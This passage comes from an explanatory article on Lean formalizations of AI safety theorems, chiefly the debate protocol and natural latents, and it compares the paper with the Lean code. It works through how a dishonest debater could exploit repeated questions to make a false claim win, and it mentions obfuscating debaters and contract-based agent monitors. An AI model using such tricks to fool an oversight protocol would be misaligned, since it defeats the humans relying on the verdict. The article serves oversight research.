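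5. If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

By Theorem 6.2 in the paper, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does, if the procedure ends in "yes" with probability above 2/3. If that probability is below 1/3, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer.

The theorem requires that if the raters' probabilities change by a small amount, the probability that the procedure ends in "yes" changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments Vera needs is proportional to K² and does not depend on the length of the procedure.

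That number can still be very large. With the constants printed in the paper, K = 1 requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 judgments, or about 20 million. The Lean version has different constants, which the paper advises readers to trust if they are unsure.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgment accurately and that a person could in principle have checked every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both as limitations. Their later paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), addresses the problem of a dishonest debater whose argument is too complicated to refute.

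### How the Lean version of the debate theorem differs

Geoffrey Irving wrote the Lean version, mainly to learn Lean 4, and Eric Wieser reviewed it. According to the project's page, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean theorem covers only the correctness of the protocol. The paper bounds running time, but the Lean code only counts questions to the raters. The paper also requires the condition on K to hold for every input to the procedure, while the Lean version requires it only for the input under debate, which makes the Lean theorem slightly stronger.

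The Lean code also differs from the paper in how it makes random draws. In the paper, Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1 so that neither controls the result, whereas in the Lean code the protocol makes the draw itself. Irving (2023) told Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that he had written his own definition of probability, limited to finitely many outcomes, because it simplified the proofs. That definition cannot express a random real number. The change is harmless if whoever runs the debate has a trustworthy random number generator.

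A comment in Irving's posted code cites the wrong figure of the paper, one that shows a protocol without randomness. He announced the result with "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", and Kevin Buzzard asked whether these were marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and called the wording lazy. The paper uses "soundness 2/5" because it defines soundness as the chance that a false claim wins. The two phrases are equivalent, but a reader who applied the paper's definition to "soundness 3/5" would conclude that false claims can win more than half the time.

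The most serious difference concerns repeated questions, which the paper allows. Suppose a procedure asks raters the same question two million times, and half of all raters would say yes. The procedure ends in "yes" if the first million answers contain at least 1,000 more yeses than the second million. This happens by chance about 8% of the time, so the correct verdict is "no". If the raters' probability of saying yes changes, it changes equally for both halves, so the procedure meets the paper's condition with K = 1.

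A dishonest Alice can state 50.2% throughout the first half and 49.8% throughout the second. Bob estimates the true probability from samples, so he has to tolerate small discrepancies, and in the paper he objects only when the discrepancy exceeds about 0.33 percentage points. The first half then gets about 4,000 more yeses than the second, and Alice almost always wins with a false claim.

The paper's proof does not account for this case. It compares the debate with a run of the procedure in which slightly different raters answer, but those raters must have a fixed probability of saying yes each time the same question comes up. Alice's probabilities for the repeated question change halfway through.

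Lean accepted a proof that essentially this protocol works. With other constants, a longer procedure would defeat it in the same way, so the Lean definitions must exclude such examples. They probably give the raters the whole record of earlier answers with each question, as the posted code does for Alice, Bob and Vera. Then no question occurs twice, and the condition on K also has to cover raters whose answers drift over time. The procedure in the example would need a K of about 900 instead of 1.

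If so, the Lean theorem assumes more than the paper's theorem, and the paper's version needs correcting. Anyone applying the result should therefore take the condition on K from the Lean code.

### Why the latents theorem was easier to check

The two cases differ in how much a reviewer had to read and in who wrote the statement:

| | Natural latents | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the Lean statement | Lorell with language models; another researcher without AI | Irving |
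| Who or what checked it | several readers, AI models and the comparator | Wieser |
| What the statement needs | finite distributions, entropy and mutual information | probability, computation, raters, the protocol, honest players and correctness |
| Earlier agreement on the meaning | formulas that several people had worked with for over a year | definitions in a paper that appeared with the code |

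The definitions behind the debate theorem fill four files. Each definition requires the author to make a choice that the paper's prose leaves open, such as what the raters see. A person who formalized the theorem from the paper alone would have had to make the same choices, and comparing the two versions could have revealed the problem with repeated questions.

The natural latents theorem allowed fewer such choices. Extending it to more variables required choosing between weak and strong latents, and a mistake occurred there.

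The debate statement did not match the paper even though a human wrote it, and the natural latents statement was not wrong despite AI involvement. But Irving knew what he meant and could answer Buzzard within a minute. People can't rely as much on an AI's explanation of its own statement, so the independent version mattered a great deal for natural latents.

### Other formalized results

Several other projects from 2026 document their statements in ways that help a reviewer. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI coding agents, has an index that links each theorem to its Lean code and marks statistical claims that the code assumes as hypotheses instead of proving. The paper also lists examples that show the theorems are not vacuous.

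The index is necessary because the names in the code are misleading and could lead a reader to check the wrong statement. Theorem 10 in the paper bounds an error rate in training, but the Lean theorem called `thm1_training_error_bound` proves only an identity behind that bound. The bound itself has another name.

The monitor designed by David and colleagues lets an agent act only within a contract. In their paper, they mark each result that has a counterpart in Lean.

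Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, a related case from the theory of rational agents, formalizes Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. The project keeps the AI prover's input and output in separate folders, next to a final version that people cleaned up by hand, so a reviewer can see whether the statement changed.

In *lunatic at large's shortform*, the pseudonymous author wants people to formalize open alignment questions before anyone gives them to AI provers. One obstacle is that Mathlib contains almost no game theory, so anyone who formalizes a claim about several agents must first define games, strategies and equilibria.
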